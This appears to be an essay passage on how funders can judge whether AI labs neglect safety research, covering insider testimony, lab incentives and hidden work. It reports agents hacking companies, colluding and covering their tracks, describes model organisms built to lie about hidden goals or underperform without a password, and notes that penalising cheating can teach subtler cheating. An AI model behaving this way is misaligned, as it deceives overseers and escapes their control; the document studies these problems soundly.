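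The most important question in the table is whether lessons from current models will carry over to future AI. The answer depends on how future AI will behave, so even a complete list of the researchers at every lab could leave it uncertain. The same commenter thought it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help, but saw a real chance that the methods would stop working if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

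### What insiders can add

Employees can answer some of the factual questions, such as whether a team exists, and colleagues could contradict them if they were wrong. Whether the team's work is enough is a judgement, and employees have reasons to judge it kindly because they chose to work at the lab and may own shares in it.

Insiders' assessments can also go out of date quickly. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's Boaz Barak said that "we do not see very significant scheming or collusion in models", and that this allowed the company to use some models to monitor others, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) recounts that over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated with each other without authorization and tried to cover their tracks. Barak may have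 been right about the models he had seen, but a funder who stopped supporting collusion research because of his statement would have made a mistake.

A statement deserves more weight when it doesn't suit the speaker's employer. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. He wrote in his statement about the role that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*. Two months later, Christiano (2026) argued in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that nobody could yet rely on any of the available fixes for models that cheat to get high scores.

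Christiano was speaking for himself, had only just joined the board and can't know everything that happens at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Still, if OpenAI had secretly solved this problem, he would be more likely than most people to have heard, and he would be unlikely to say the opposite in public lectures. His view is fairly good evidence against a secret solution at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about effort, since hundreds of people could be working on the problem without having solved it.

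Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab has a problem properly covered. If it does, an employee will say so 90% of the time. If it doesn't, the employee will still say so 60% of the time, out of loyalty or optimism. A reassurance should then raise the outsider's estimate only to 60%, while an admission that the problem isn't covered should lower it to 20%. These figures are invented, but an admission will be more informative than a reassurance whenever employees tend to reassure people.

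People who have left a lab may tend the other way, especially if they left because they thought it was neglecting their work. They can also have a lot to lose by talking. William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 and signed a non-disparagement agreement to keep the right to sell his shares. He told TIME, in *Two Former OpenAI Employees On the Need for Whistleblower Protections*, that speaking publicly might cost him millions of dollars, although OpenAI had said it didn't intend to enforce the agreement. His willingness to take that risk makes it more likely that he was sincere, but it doesn't make him typical of people who stayed or left quietly.

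Seeing the field up close can also lower people's estimates of how much work is going on. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an earlier forum post, describes assuming from a distance that plenty of people were working on the safety of general AI, then concluding after seeing the field "more up close" that there were far fewer.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may make insiders' accounts even less representative. The three warned in a letter to the company's safety leadership that their dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. One of its research leaders wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But Understanding AI points out that a company that had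 retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it, so remaining staff can't rely on such a denial. Staff who are especially worried about losing their jobs will probably say less than others, whatever they think of the lab's research.

At least one outside group has compared insiders' claims with internal data. According to Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, METR examined Anthropic's records on the pace of AI progress and found that they matched public trends and lab employees' accounts. This supports trusting insiders, but employees can more easily notice that their own work is going faster than know whether a company of several thousand people is neglecting research on debate.

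### What the 2024 survey predicted

Outsiders can also try to work out what a lab is doing from what it stands to gain. Delaney and colleagues asked how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, the regulation it faced and the usefulness of its products. They expected lasting gaps in three areas:

| Area | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | Few customers would notice, and deliberately misaligned models might cause alarm | Results could encourage new rules or help to prove negligence | Findings from simple models would do little for products |
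| Multi-agent safety | It may be unclear whom to blame when several systems interact | Unclear responsibility makes rules hard to write | Valuable, because commercial agents will need to cooperate |
| Safety by design | Speculative, long-term work gets little attention | Regulators can't easily require it until it shows results | Unlikely to improve current models, and safer systems may be less capable at first |

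Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out the values of founders and staff. All three companies were founded partly out of concern about large-scale risks, but they couldn't see how that concern would lead a company to favor one research area over another. They also thought companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew. They made one exception for Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered work on model organisms and might continue it despite the usual incentives.

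If several labs later publish a few good papers in an area, that would count against a predicted gap there. A lack of papers wouldn't confirm the gap, because the labs might be doing the work without publishing it.

#### Model organisms

This prediction has been the least accurate, at least for Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of techniques for making models more honest, which it tested on several model organisms. The researchers trained one model to follow an encrypted secret instruction and lie about it when asked, another to pursue a malign hidden goal and lie about that, and a third to answer maths questions correctly only if the prompt contained a strong password. Because the researchers knew what each model was hiding, they could check whether an honesty technique made the model reveal it.

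Delaney and colleagues expected findings from model organisms to be of little use for products. They recognised that researchers could test safety techniques on model organisms, but their analysis of usefulness left out the commercial value of testing honesty training this way. They also assigned each paper to only one category and would probably have filed Anthropic's study under honesty, so their count would not show this use of model organisms.

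OpenAI's 2025 paper on how misalignment spreads from one task to others arguably belongs here too, since studying that spread usually means first teaching a model to misbehave. By early 2026, Transformer described model organisms as an established kind of research that had produced many of the early demonstrations of misalignment. Labs may still do less of this research than they should, but a funder can no longer assume that they avoid it because it is embarrassing or legally risky.

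#### Multi-agent safety

The prediction by Delaney and colleagues was about half right here. They expected the subject to become more relevant as companies built more autonomous agents, but thought that uncertainty about who was to blame might still discourage research. They had already noticed some interest among senior people at the labs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind were on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit that funds such research. But board membership takes only a few days a year and is very weak evidence of what a company's staff are doing.

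The argument about unclear blame is strongest for systems from different developers. When copies of one company's model cause trouble together, that company gets the blame and has a strong reason to prevent a repeat. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were all OpenAI's, so it was clear who was responsible. By September, OpenAI's system card for Astra included tests of unwanted contact between agents.

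The original reasoning still applies to accidents between different companies' agents. To study these accidents properly, rival labs might have to test their systems together. Delaney and colleagues mention obstacles such as competition law, the effort of coordinating and the fear of revealing trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI have since evaluated each other's models, so the obstacles aren't insurmountable, but testing a rival's model isn't the same as studying how both companies' agents interact in a shared marketplace. This part of multi-agent safety could be badly neglected while research on interactions among a single company's agents gets plenty of attention.

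#### Safety by design

The prediction about safety by design seems to have held, though it is the hardest of the three to test. The clearest sign of continuing work at a lab is Google DeepMind's agent foundations research, which Nguyen and Barnett added to their list. Delaney and colleagues counted agent foundations as safety by design. The addition doesn't show how many people at Google DeepMind work on it.

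There may be reasons for so little work besides a lack of commercial value. MIRI, which had nothing to sell, moved away from agent foundations because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Several commenters under *PSA* discussed why theoretical work had gone out of fashion, and one blamed the difficulty of seeing how it fits with today's language models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research and FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, told Transformer that he had quit his job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work, as he thinks current methods will be enough. A lab researcher with complete freedom might also choose not to do such work.

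An area that labs neglect may still get money from elsewhere. When Delaney and colleagues wrote their report, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was already putting £59 million into AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. A funder choosing a grant in safety by design would therefore need to know which part of the field was short of money, as well as that labs had little interest in it.

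#### Honesty, and the limits of the method

Delaney and colleagues also expected labs to do more work on honesty because customers value it, and warned that, for the same reason, labs might not publish the results. Labs seem to have done more of this work, and to have published more of it than Delaney and colleagues feared.

Anthropic published its comparison in 2025. By January 2026, Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had described a method called confessions. After completing a task, the model writes a second answer reporting any misbehaviour, and that answer is rewarded only for honesty. Admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the original task. The researchers hope this makes it easier for the model to tell the truth than to invent a convincing lie.

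These publications are good evidence against the claim that staff who work on honesty never share what they learn, but they may contain only a small part of what those staff have learned. A lab can publish a neat experiment and keep the training data, the failed versions and months of practical experience to itself.

Labs' incentives were a better guide to what they would work on than to what they would publish. Even the predictions about what they would work on depended on how well the research was categorized. Labs found a commercial use for model organisms as part of another agenda, and multi-agent safety turned out to include problems with very different incentives.

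### Earlier hidden work or a later start?

A lab that publishes a new paper on a supposedly neglected subject may have been working on it all along or may have only just begun. An outsider who always assumes hidden work will overestimate past effort, and may then expect too much from labs that have published nothing on the subject.

Anthropic's honesty study gives an unusually direct clue that the company was already doing similar work before the study appeared. The best technique was to train the model to be honest using data unrelated to the tests, which the company says "resembles practices already used at Anthropic". The remark doesn't indicate when the practice began or how many people worked on it. It also covers only the honesty training, and the researchers may have built the model organisms specially for the study.

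OpenAI's test with a planted shortcut suggests that the lab was not quietly covering this area beforehand, because the company says it developed the test after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's simulated message board also closely resembles an incident from that summer. Some staff may have worried about contact between agents for years, but the tests look like a response to events, and an outsider who inferred a large secret programme from them would probably have been wrong.

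Sometimes the earlier work was never hidden at all, as with the public DeepMind papers on multi-agent safety that the 2024 search missed.

### Does hidden work make outside work redundant?

Outsiders can have good reason to work on a problem a lab is already working on, because the lab's private solution may help only its own models.

Suppose a lab's secret project has a 50% chance of solving a problem, but only for the lab's own models, which account for a third of the risk. A university team has a 20% chance of solving it and would publish a method that every lab would use. If the lab weren't working on the problem, the university project would remove 20% of the risk on average. The lab's project alone would remove a sixth of the risk on average, so the university project would remove 20% of the remaining five-sixths, or about 17% of the total. If the lab published its solution and every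 lab used it, the university project would remove only 10% of the total.

In this hypothetical example, the university project loses half its value if the lab does the same work openly, but only a little if the lab does it in secret. The lab's secrecy is therefore a reason to fund some of the same work again.

The calculation assumes that the two projects succeed or fail independently, which is often too optimistic. If a well-equipped lab has tried a method and found that it doesn't work, the university's chance with the same method may be nearer 5% than 20%. The university and its funder won't know this unless the lab tells them, and a short note from the lab about what it tried could keep a whole grant from being wasted. Labs have less reason to keep failures secret than successful methods, although knowing about a failure can still help a competitor avoid the same method.

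Outsiders' chances of contributing something new also depend on the subject. One commenter under *PSA* wrote that the main companies have grown so much, and share so much less, that outsiders now have less influence and often can't use or train large models. A university team with a small model may have little to add to the honesty training of a commercial model. Delaney and colleagues thought academia was better placed for interpretability, because improving its techniques doesn't require the largest models. Mathematical theory requires even less access to models. Lab staff are also likely to have already tried the obvious ideas in the areas where outsiders depend most on the labs' models.

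Researchers take some unpublished knowledge with them when they change labs. When Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, he said he would continue his research on using AI to assist safety work. He presumably remembered which approaches had disappointed him, even if he couldn't discuss the details. Such moves spread lessons among frontier labs more than to outsiders, because labs can hire each other's researchers far more easily than a university or small nonprofit can.

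Publication also lets other people find mistakes. After OpenAI published its work on confessions, one of its researchers agreed with a critic that the team hadn't chosen tests to provoke dishonest confessions. The tests provoked bad behaviour in the main answer instead. The researcher also agreed that the model confessed quite well even without the extra training, as the paper had acknowledged. The method may still be useful, and the researcher remained cautiously optimistic about it. But anyone deciding whether honesty research needs more money now knows that the team hadn't done an important test. If the project had stayed internal, they would have had to hope that a colleague raised the same objection.

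Outside checks are especially important for research on deception, because the lab may not know that a method has failed. Christiano argues that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. A lab that trained its model this way could detect fewer lies and reasonably conclude that the model had become more honest. Outside testers might try questions the lab hadn't thought of and find that the model had learned to avoid only the lies the lab could catch.
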